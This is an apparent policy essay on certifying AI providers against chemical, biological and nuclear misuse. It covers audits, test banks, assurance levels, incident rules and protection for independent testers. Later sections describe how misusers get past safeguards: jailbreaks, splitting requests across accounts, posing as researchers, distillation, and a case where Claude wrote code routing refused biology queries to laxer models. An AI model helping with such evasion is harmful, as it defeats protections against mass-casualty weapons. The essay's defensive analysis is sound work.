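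Independent researchers have no such permission. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing what they find. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he has a stake, but the problem affects certification directly because a certifier tests a model for a few weeks, while outsiders could keep looking for the rest of the year. A scheme that protects developers from lawsuits could require them, in return, to offer a safe harbour to researchers who report faults responsibly.

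Changing the questions regularly is the best defence against training to the test, but it is expensive. If a certifier replaces 180 technical questions every six months, and two specialists each spend half an hour on every new question at $200 an hour, each round costs $36,000. A statistically stronger test would need 8,000 questions, which would cost $1.6 million per round. Certifiers could share one bank of questions and replace a quarter of it at a time, but a single leak would then damage every certificate that relied on the bank. They would also have to try old and new questions on the same reference model, because a harder set could otherwise raise the pass mark unintentionally.

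Appeals would also use up questions. A company that loses its legal protection over 13 failures will want to see all 13, and a fair process would have to disclose them to the company. The certifier could not safely reuse those questions.

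## Auditing what outside tests cannot see, and keeping the certificate current

An outside tester can count refusals and note when an account stops working, but can't tell whether anybody read an alert. The host may have suspended the account because a trained reviewer understood the danger, or because the tester's payment card looked suspicious. To judge monitoring, staffing and enforcement, the certifier has to audit the host from the inside. It also has to keep checking after it issues the certificate, because the host will keep changing the system.

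### Records, interviews and flagged accounts

An auditor would start with the documents that describe how monitoring should work, such as the rules for reviewers, the staff rota and the contracts with app makers. Automatic software logs are better evidence because nobody writes them for the audit. If Larkspur's rota puts two reviewers on duty at 3 a.m., the access log should show them opening flagged conversations around then. If the log has no entries between midnight and seven on most nights, the auditor should ask why.

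Configuration records show which filters run on which models, at what thresholds and for which customers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a company may give particular customers versions with different guardrails. An auditor could correctly approve Larkspur's public app and never learn that a large business customer uses the same model with a filter switched off.

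Interviews help the auditor interpret the records. Reviewers should speak without their managers present. Each could describe the last serious alert they handled, and the auditor can then check that description against the log. Sales staff may know whether a big customer ever got an account restored over a reviewer's objections.

The auditor should also reread a sample of flagged accounts, including ones the host cleared. This shows whether reviewers follow their own rules, but it's a poor way to find missed attackers. In the earlier example of a host with 10 million accounts, the second stage of monitoring cleared about 9,900 innocent users and mistakenly cleared nine attackers. An auditor who reread a random 300 of those accounts would miss all nine about three times in four.

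### Test traffic

Planted accounts avoid this problem because the auditor already knows which ones are dangerous. Governments already test other safeguards this way. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and, within 28 days, got a genuine licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They also applied to Maryland, but withdrew when state officials planned to visit the premises.

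With access to the host's records, an auditor can find out why a planted account wasn't suspended. Suppose the auditor plants 40 accounts and the host suspends 26. An outside tester would learn only that the host missed 14. The internal records might show that software flagged 38 accounts, and that reviewers opened 30 of those, judged 27 dangerous and suspended 26. The largest loss would then be the eight flagged accounts that reviewers never opened. Larkspur would need more reviewers, and a better detector would only lengthen their queue. The time stamps would also show how long each step took, and whether it took longer at weekends.

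The company has to agree to such a test, but its reviewers shouldn't know when it will happen. The contract could allow planted accounts at any time during the year and name two senior people who know about them. Before starting, the auditor could give the company a hash of the list of accounts, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the list but would change if anyone altered it. Neither side could later dispute which accounts were tests. Reviewers should treat every suspicious account as real and suspend it before checking any claim that it is a test, because an attacker could also claim to be an auditor. The two informed people would step in only if the company was about to call the police.

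Dangerous test questions create their own risk. The host could add a fictional chemical to its list of restricted substances, so that testers can ask for help making something that doesn't exist. This would test every step from the flag to the suspension quite safely. But it wouldn't show whether the filters recognise real weapons work, so a few specialists would still have to write realistic requests.

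### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see. The paper by Brundage, who leads the audit non-profit AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; selected documents; key staff | Obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
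| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; sample logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sustained deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
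| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Larkspur's auditor could test refusals thoroughly but would mostly take the company's word that somebody reads alerts overnight. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the rota with the logs. An AAL-3 auditor would see the loosened classifier soon after the change, and an AAL-4 auditor should find out if Larkspur secretly ran an unfiltered copy for a favoured client.

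Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A certificate that covers monitored access needs at least AAL-2, because AAL-1 can't detect whether staff do what the documents describe. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. That assumption is weaker when a favourable result protects the company from lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

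But the higher levels aren't ready. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be by mid-year, given some investment. It put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at best. The audit costs are rough estimates, but they are small compared with the legal benefit. The developer in the earlier hypothetical would have paid up to $18 million a year for immunity, so a $1 million audit would hardly have discouraged it. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

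### Matching the tested system to the one customers use

An audit is of little use if customers get a different system from the one audited. The paper calls one form of this problem configuration drift, in which the model stays the same while the company changes a filter, a hidden instruction or the rule that decides which model answers each question. An auditor has three ways to look for it.

Checking version records is the cheapest method. The host computes a hash of the model's parameters and of each configuration file, and the auditor checks at unannounced times that the hashes on the live servers match those from the test. Software companies have used hashes this way for decades. An honest host will notice its own mistakes through these checks. But because the host produces the records, a dishonest one could show the auditor a compliant server and send customers to another.

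Repeat tests from ordinary accounts don't depend on the host's honesty. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University tested 31 services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the models Meta had released. The researchers could download the originals for comparison, but an auditor of a closed model would need continuing access to a preserved copy of the certified system. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind among the methods for AAL-2.

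These comparisons detect large changes much more easily than small ones. Suppose the certified system gave harmful help on 5 of 500 requests. If the live system gives it on 25 of 500, somebody has almost certainly weakened the system. If it gives it on 10, chance could easily explain the difference. To reliably tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, the auditor would need to send about 2,300 requests to each system, so a company could double its failure rate without a routine check detecting it.

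Cryptographic attestation would provide the strongest evidence. A processor measures the software loaded onto it and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker built in, so the auditor can check the signature and the host can't easily forge it. Apple has used a form of this since 2024 in its cloud service for AI features. A customer's device sends data only to servers it has verified are running software that Apple has published for inspection. The technique is much less mature for audits of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip that protect both the model and the auditor's tests. The trial covered only small systems that customers weren't using.

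Attestation also proves only what runs on the machines it covers. If filters run on separate servers, those servers need attestation too, and the auditor must still confirm that every customer's request passes through the filters. For now, a certifier would do best to combine version records with repeat tests and ask for attestation later.

### What companies have promised in writing

An auditor needs a definite standard to compare the company's practice with. At present, auditors usually use the company's own safety framework, which explains how it will handle catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would also use this framework.

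Most companies promise very little in these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

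Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. An auditor could not find a company in breach of that wording, because a company that considered nothing would still comply.

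The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, scored only what companies had written. A company may do more than its framework says, and some of the documents have probably changed in the year since. But an auditor also has to rely on written commitments, because a company can stop a good practice it never promised without breaking any of them. The law may even encourage vagueness, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to promise less. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

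A safe-harbour certificate should therefore define its duties in terms an auditor can check. For example, if it requires reviewers to open every serious flag within an hour, an auditor can find the company's breaches in a log.

### Which changes need a new assessment

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed rules on keeping an assessment current, though LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in early September. The bill would require developers to publish a risk report before releasing a new model or one with a "substantial modification". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines that term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and adding a feature.

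The definition is partly circular, because a change needs a fresh assessment if it is the kind of change that makes a fresh assessment necessary. The examples also don't include a weakened filter, which was Larkspur's change. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Each large developer must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer makes the first judgment.

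Brundage and colleagues would count more changes as potentially important, including a relaxed filter threshold, a replaced classifier and new routing for some users. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require recertification. If every adjustment cancelled the certificate, a host that discovered a jailbreak might leave it open until the certifier could approve the repair. Larkspur could instead be allowed to tighten a filter at once, as long as it told the certifier and reran the tests for false refusals, but need the certifier's approval before loosening one.

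Medical regulation offers a way to make this faster. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each change must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A host could get a range of filter settings approved in the same way.

New models are a bigger problem because they arrive so often. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, loosened its biology filters in August, and replaced it with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 before the end of November. Between July and November, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4. If an IVO had reported on Fable 5 at its launch and waited the full six months the FRONTIER Act allows before reporting again, it would have missed two new versions and a major filter change in the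 meantime.

A certificate for one named model would therefore be out of date long before its printed expiry date. Suppose a host releases a model every ten weeks and the certifier needs 18 days to test each one, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. If testing starts on launch day, the host's newest model is uncertified about a quarter of the time. If every release needed a full AAL-2 audit lasting three months, no model would be certified before its successor arrived.

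Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. A certifier could examine staffing and procedures once a year, test each new model and its filters before release, and use software to monitor the configuration continuously. The certificate would then have one part for the company, with a fixed expiry date, and one for each model, which would lapse if the configuration moved outside the approved range. This would work only if the host gave testers access before launch, and a company racing its competitors may not want to wait even 18 days.

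California's SB 813 deals with none of this. The final text on GovBuddy makes an audit relevant in court but does not specify how long it stays relevant or what happens if the company changes the system. A judge or jury would have to decide how much weight to give a two-year-old audit.

### Incidents, suspension and the gap in protection

A certifier also needs to hear about failures. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell the police if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers stolen parameters, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used. It probably wouldn't cover the attack on the railway station either, because forty injuries fall short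 of the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. California has its own reporting rule, but *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and co-authors, argues that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The list should be longer for a certificate. The certifier could require the host to report any universal jailbreak for weapons queries, any confirmed weapons case, and any monitoring failure lasting more than a few hours. These reports would give the certifier a chance to act before anyone was hurt.

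If an IVO concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds, it has seven days under the FRONTIER Act to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. This period starts when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an IVO that takes two months to notice a loosened filter can still meet the deadline. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge the response. In an emergency, the IVO must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or for 90 days at a time under a final one.

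None of these steps affects a developer's protection from lawsuits, because the bill offers none. A safe-harbour law would have to specify what happens to a claim if the certificate had lapsed at some point between the model's answers and the injury. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, protection depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, which is the wrong date for a weapon that takes months to make. Suppose Larkspur's attacker had got his answers after its unapproved change loosened the classifier, and Larkspur had then repaired the classifier and regained its certificate a week before the attack. Larkspur would have been protected even though its change had helped him. If he had instead got the same answers from the certified system and attacked after the certificate expired, Larkspur would have lost its protection for no good reason.

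The safe harbour should depend on whether the certificate was valid when the model gave the help. For anyone to prove this, the host would have to keep a record of which model and filters handled each request. The record need not include the text of the conversation, so the host could keep it for years with little loss of privacy.

When a certified system turns out to have a hole, the company could keep its protection for a week if it reported the hole within a day and started to repair it, but lose protection from the day of discovery if it kept quiet. Ending protection as soon as anyone at the company found the hole would give staff a reason not to look, and continuing it until the certifier withdrew the certificate would give the company little reason to hurry. People injured during the week of protection would have no claim, which is another argument for requiring the company to carry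 insurance that pays them anyway.

### Trade secrets, private conversations and dangerous material

A company has reason to limit what auditors see, because details of its models are valuable to competitors and an auditor who works for several companies could leak them by accident. Companies usually address this by letting auditors read documents on company premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. Companies considering a merger similarly use "clean teams", who see the other side's secrets but take no part in business decisions that could exploit them.

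The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff, while letting developers impose reasonable security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO must describe any important limit in its report, but that description may not be enough for a certificate. If Larkspur won't show its overnight access logs, the certifier can't know whether anyone was there, and should treat the requirement as failed. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing has similar rules for companies that refuse access without a good reason.

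Users' privacy is harder to protect, because the people in the flagged conversations never agreed to an audit. An auditor can read a small random sample of these conversations on the host's system, with names removed, and the host can log each time the auditor reads one. Software could summarise the rest, though the auditor would need to check some summaries against the originals. Planted accounts also help, since an auditor can read all their conversations without intruding on anyone.

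A set of well-designed weapons questions with a model's best answers would be useful to an attacker, so the answers should stay on secured machines and few people should see them together with the questions. For nuclear questions, government staff with the right clearances may have to run the tests and tell the certifier only the result.

These precautions reduce what the public can read. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment, with reasons for the redactions. If an attorney general thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the matter. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. A published certificate could still state the assurance level, the test dates, the error rates and everything the auditor asked for but didn't get, without helping an attacker.

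### Legal protection for independent testers

A certifier's contract allows it to attack the model. Other researchers usually have no such contract, and their work looks exactly like misuse to a monitoring system. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers feared lawsuits. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects. As a result, some researchers study milder problems that are less likely to annoy a company, and some share serious findings only with friends. Companies do invite outsiders to test their models, but they can favour people who are friendly to them.

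The paper proposes that companies protect people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing faults. A legal safe harbour would protect these testers from legal action, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or it could review suspensions quickly and explain its decisions.

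Companies can now adopt standard wording for researchers' legal protection, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite people to report security flaws. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would block the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm on request that the work was in good faith.

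The statement doesn't explicitly promise to keep a researcher's account open, and it doesn't bind third parties, such as a cloud company that hosts the model. A company also can't waive the criminal law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy concerns flaws in computer security. A researcher who got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent couldn't be sure the policy applied, and nuclear questions might also involve classified information.

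Some companies pay for attacks on their weapons safeguards under stricter terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, but only to accepted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement. Such contests help the company find and fix faults, but a certifier or a victim's lawyer may never hear of those faults.

If a certificate requires the host to protect researchers, it should protect them from both lawsuits and losing their accounts, and registered researchers should send their findings to the certifier and the company at the same time. Exempting researchers completely from the monitoring of weapons queries would be reckless, because an attacker might steal a researcher's login. The host could suspend a registered account as it would any other, then restore it within two days if the researcher's institution confirmed the work. This would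 slow the research a little, but each suspension would give the certifier another test of the monitoring.

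## What determined misusers can still do

A company that passes every test and audit still controls only its own service. An attacker who fails there can try another model, or get harmless-looking help from the certified one and do the rest himself. How much certification hinders him depends on his skills, money and other options.

### From the lone amateur to the state

Certification is most effective against unskilled individuals. They need the model to explain nearly everything, so they have to ask many questions, some openly dangerous, and each one gives the filters and monitoring another chance to catch them. In April 2026, three biologists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its separate filters switched off. The model usually discussed concepts but withheld practical detail, which SecureBio thinks probably limits its value to novices.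 Certification is less effective against simple attacks, such as poisoning, because the attacker may need only a few answers.

A trained scientist working alone needs less help than a novice and knows how to ask for it without mentioning a weapon. General answers that frustrate a novice may show an experienced person where a project is likely to get stuck and which design software to use. Some of GPT-5.5's refusals also contained part of the answer. In one test it declined to recommend a tool for a risky purpose, then named several suitable ones "in general". Identity checks do little against such a scientist, whose credentials are real, as Bruce Ivins's were. Monitoring is more useful because it ties a real name to a record of questions, which may deter some people and would help investigators afterwards.

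An organised group can buy accounts, hire specialists and divide the work so that no single member's questions look alarming. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited chemists, built a plant to make sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological weapons failed, and a model that could diagnose failed experiments might have helped it a great deal. Refusals alone would not stop such a group from getting ordinary laboratory advice. But more members and accounts mean more chances of a mistake, and one suspicious account can lead a host to others that share a payment card or an internet address.

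A state has its own laboratories and can run models on its own computers. It can also send people through vetting who sincerely believe their work is harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist would show a genuine passport and honestly describe a harmless purpose. Certified hosts are mainly an inconvenience to a state, although strict access rules may keep the state from using the newest models for some months.

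### Misuse on record

The clearest public cases of violent attackers consulting chatbots involve explosives, not CBRN weapons. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and came with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and the FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

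The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are closer to what a certificate would cover, but they involve working scientists whose aims outsiders don't know. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes "several potential plots", but Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

The cases are better evidence about safeguards than about plots. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research on enhancing the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful and sometimes long-lasting fever. The filters also let a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals use only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Work in the other three cases, on poxvirus genes and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered. Someone using a reseller's account got Opus 5 to draft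 a complete poxvirus grant application in about an hour.

The filters had worked as designed. Anthropic built them to keep known weapons from novices, and these were professionals doing new research with plausible medical uses. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. Under a certificate that covered only monitoring and CBRN refusal, it might have had no clear reason to ban them.

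Anthropic's most openly military cases involved conventional weapons, which a CBRN certificate would not have covered. In one of the six conventional-weapons cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The filters blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude why.

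These records can't show how common misuse is, because they include only what hosts notice and choose to publish. In one 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the cases described here is known to have produced a CBRN weapon.

### Breaking the certified model

An attacker may still prefer the strongest model and try to jailbreak it. Following a convoluted jailbreak prompt can use up some of a model's ability and make it a worse adviser, but this effect was much smaller in the strongest model tested than in the weakest. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly biological. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its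 normal score. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it had as much time as possible to reason.

An attacker would choose an effective jailbreak rather than an average one, and the most effective jailbreak in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Performance fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact. In a preliminary test of a longer task using software tools, some jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%, so multiple-choice scores may understate the loss on a real project. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still advise companies not to rely on any meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe. A certifier should assume that a universal jailbreak gives the attacker nearly all of the model's capability.

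### Moving to a weaker host

Switching hosts is easier than getting past a strong host's safeguards. The chikungunya application had reached Claude through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

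Anyone who wants a more permissive model has many to choose from. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers, whose refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the permissive models were old or small, and so less useful to an attacker, but some were neither.

The certified company can also be the one offering the weaker model, as in the bird flu case. Anthropic regards that case as a success, since the researcher got much less help than a stronger model would have given. That is fair as long as the weaker model really is weak. A certificate should list which of the company's models it covers, and the certifier should test the others often enough to know that none can give serious help.

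### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker using an open-weight model needs no host, and nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how good the open models are.

In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The table compares the assessment's findings with other estimates from 2026.

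| Source | Open-weight models behind closed ones by | Abilities compared |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | About 4 months | General |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | General |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | General |
| AISI, on both models | 4 to 5 months | Hacking |

None of these figures is specific to biology or chemistry. The most direct comparison in biology is from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical troubleshooting questions. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

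CAISI's science tests support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On olympiad problems in the same subjects, it scored 74.5%, against 83.0% for Mythos Preview and 79.0% for GPT-5.5. These gaps are small, but scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to score higher, and neither test measures skill at making weapons or reports a separate score for chemistry. Open models probably trail in biology and chemistry by months rather than years, though this is less certain for chemistry.

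Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If open-weight models trail in biology by the same four to eight months as they do in general, one would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. Anyone could then download roughly the abilities that Anthropic has been guarding with filters, vetting and 30-day logs. Even with its refusals intact, GLM-5.2 already answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested.

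Using an open model well still takes money and skill. A large one needs expensive hardware or rented servers, which an amateur may struggle to set up. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this barrier is falling for specialised biology models, because AI coding assistants now do much of the work of adapting them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points out that a model that works on genetic sequences cannot recognise the user's intent or refuse a request, so a refusal criterion cannot be applied to it.

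### Splitting the work and borrowing an identity

A misuser who stays with certified hosts can still spread innocent-looking questions over many sessions, accounts and companies. The Yemeni group did this so that no single session revealed the whole programme. A Russian buyer of military goods had little need to, because requests for price quotes and tender documents already look routine. In an Iranian spying case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

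Long-term monitoring can reassemble the pieces if they all pass through one host, but resellers make even that difficult. The account that produced the poxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, so its history mixed different people's work. When the pieces are spread over several hosts, no host can see the pattern unless the companies share information. Anthropic passed its findings to other AI companies in several of these cases, but only after it had discovered the misuse itself. A certificate could require hosts to share details of confirmed weapons cases with each other, within the limits of privacy law.

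Posing as a legitimate researcher is simpler still. In one of SecureBio's conversations, GPT-5.5 offered to help "if your goal is legitimate" and then continued as though the user had confirmed that it was. Vetting stops people who falsely claim to be scientists, but it doesn't stop real scientists with a hidden purpose or people using scientists' stolen logins.

### Stealing or copying a model

Someone who steals a hosted model's parameters can run it without any of the host's filters. One careless or disloyal person with access is enough for a leak. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. The parameters of a closed model are much better protected, but researchers at the think tank RAND judged in 2024 that AI companies could not yet withstand a determined theft by the most capable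 states. Neither monitored access nor CBRN refusal addresses theft, so a certificate based only on those two criteria would not cover a route that defeats both.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing the model, through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of requests and training another model on the answers. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Its research suggests that the copy can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. The copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and so has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous, but the mechanism is plausible. Monitored access may therefore also help delay the next strong open-weight model,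 by letting hosts detect mass copying.

### The weakest of three hosts

A short calculation shows why one excellent host adds little protection if others are lax. Imagine that three hosts offer equally useful models and block a dangerous request with probability 99.9%, 99% and 60%. Someone who tries each of them once gets help from at least one with probability

1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.60) ≈ 0.41

Making the two strict hosts perfect lowers this by only about two-thirds of a percentage point, to 40%. That is all the public gains from the money these hosts spend on the last fraction of a percent.

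Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the hosts fail independently, so that a refusal from one doesn't change the attacker's odds with the next. Real hosts use similar filters and tend to miss the same things. This hardly affects the result here, because the true answer must lie between 40%, the lax host's own failure rate, and 41.1%, the sum of all three failure rates. Independence matters much more when someone tries the same host repeatedly.

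If a law covering every host raised the lax host's block rate to 99%, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 41% to about 2%. But an equally capable open-weight model is in effect a host that blocks nothing, so the release of even one would return the chance to 100%.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all help as equally useful. Suppose help from either strict host's model adds four percentage points to the attacker's chance of making a working weapon, help from the lax host's weaker model adds one, and the attacker uses the best help he gets. If all three hosts blocked only 60% of requests, the models would add 2.7 points on average. If the two strong models block 99.9% and 99% while the lax host's still blocks 60%, they add 0.44 points, a reduction of 84%. If the lax host's model then catches up and also adds four points, the same safeguards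 achieve a reduction of only 48%. Certifying the strongest hosts is therefore worthwhile while their models are clearly ahead, but the benefit shrinks as other hosts' models catch up.

### From safeguards to expected harm

A certifier needs a way to judge how dangerous a model is from a result such as "attackers took 40 hours to get through". Engineers in other industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, one arguing that the model lacks the ability to help and the other that its safeguards prevent it from helping. Developers of the strongest models increasingly have to make the harder argument about safeguards.

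Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for an imaginary developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and hired attackers record how long they need to get each one answered. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time. The developer then estimates the expected yearly harm:

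R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers willing to spend different amounts of time. Safeguards work by using up that time. If an attacker needs r requests at Q a day, and getting round the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, he needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the chance of success he would otherwise have reached in r/Q days. The model's contribution to risk is R with the guarded model minus R with no model.

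In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Half the attackers give up after four weeks and half after twelve. The safeguards delay an attacker by eight weeks, so the impatient ones get nothing from the model and the patient ones have four weeks left to use it.

| Situation | Chance of success, four-week attackers | Chance of success, twelve-week attackers | Expected damage a year |
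|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.3% | $20 million |
| Model without safeguards | 0.5% | 3% | $175 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | $30 million |

The safeguards cut the model's contribution from $155 million to $10 million a year, so the model would qualify for a certificate that allowed up to $15 million a year.

Most of the inputs are guesses, however. The developer measures only how long safeguards delay attackers, and must extrapolate even that from a few hired attackers to everyone else. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and the attackers' patience and chances of success, but there are too few real attacks to check these estimates against. If the number of attempts and the damage could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the $10 million figure could be anywhere from about $1 million to $90 million. Clymer and colleagues call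 it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They prefer it to having no model, but warn that very cautious inputs would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so it excludes trained scientists, well-funded groups and states. It also assumes that attacks are slow. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore stays under it. An attacker who needs only three answers and an afternoon would finish well before the month is over. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

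"No model" is also hard to define when other models are available. If the developer counts open-weight models as part of the world without its own product, every improvement in them raises the baseline and shrinks the product's apparent contribution, so a host could pass more easily as the total danger grew. If the developer ignores them, it takes the blame for harm that would have happened anyway. The certificate has to fix the baseline in advance, and a certifier should ask to see the result under both definitions.

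Even with such poor inputs, a safety case requires the company to write down its guesses. A certifier can then check whether the conclusion still holds after a threefold change in each guess, which a refusal test score alone would not show.

### Useful delay or false assurance

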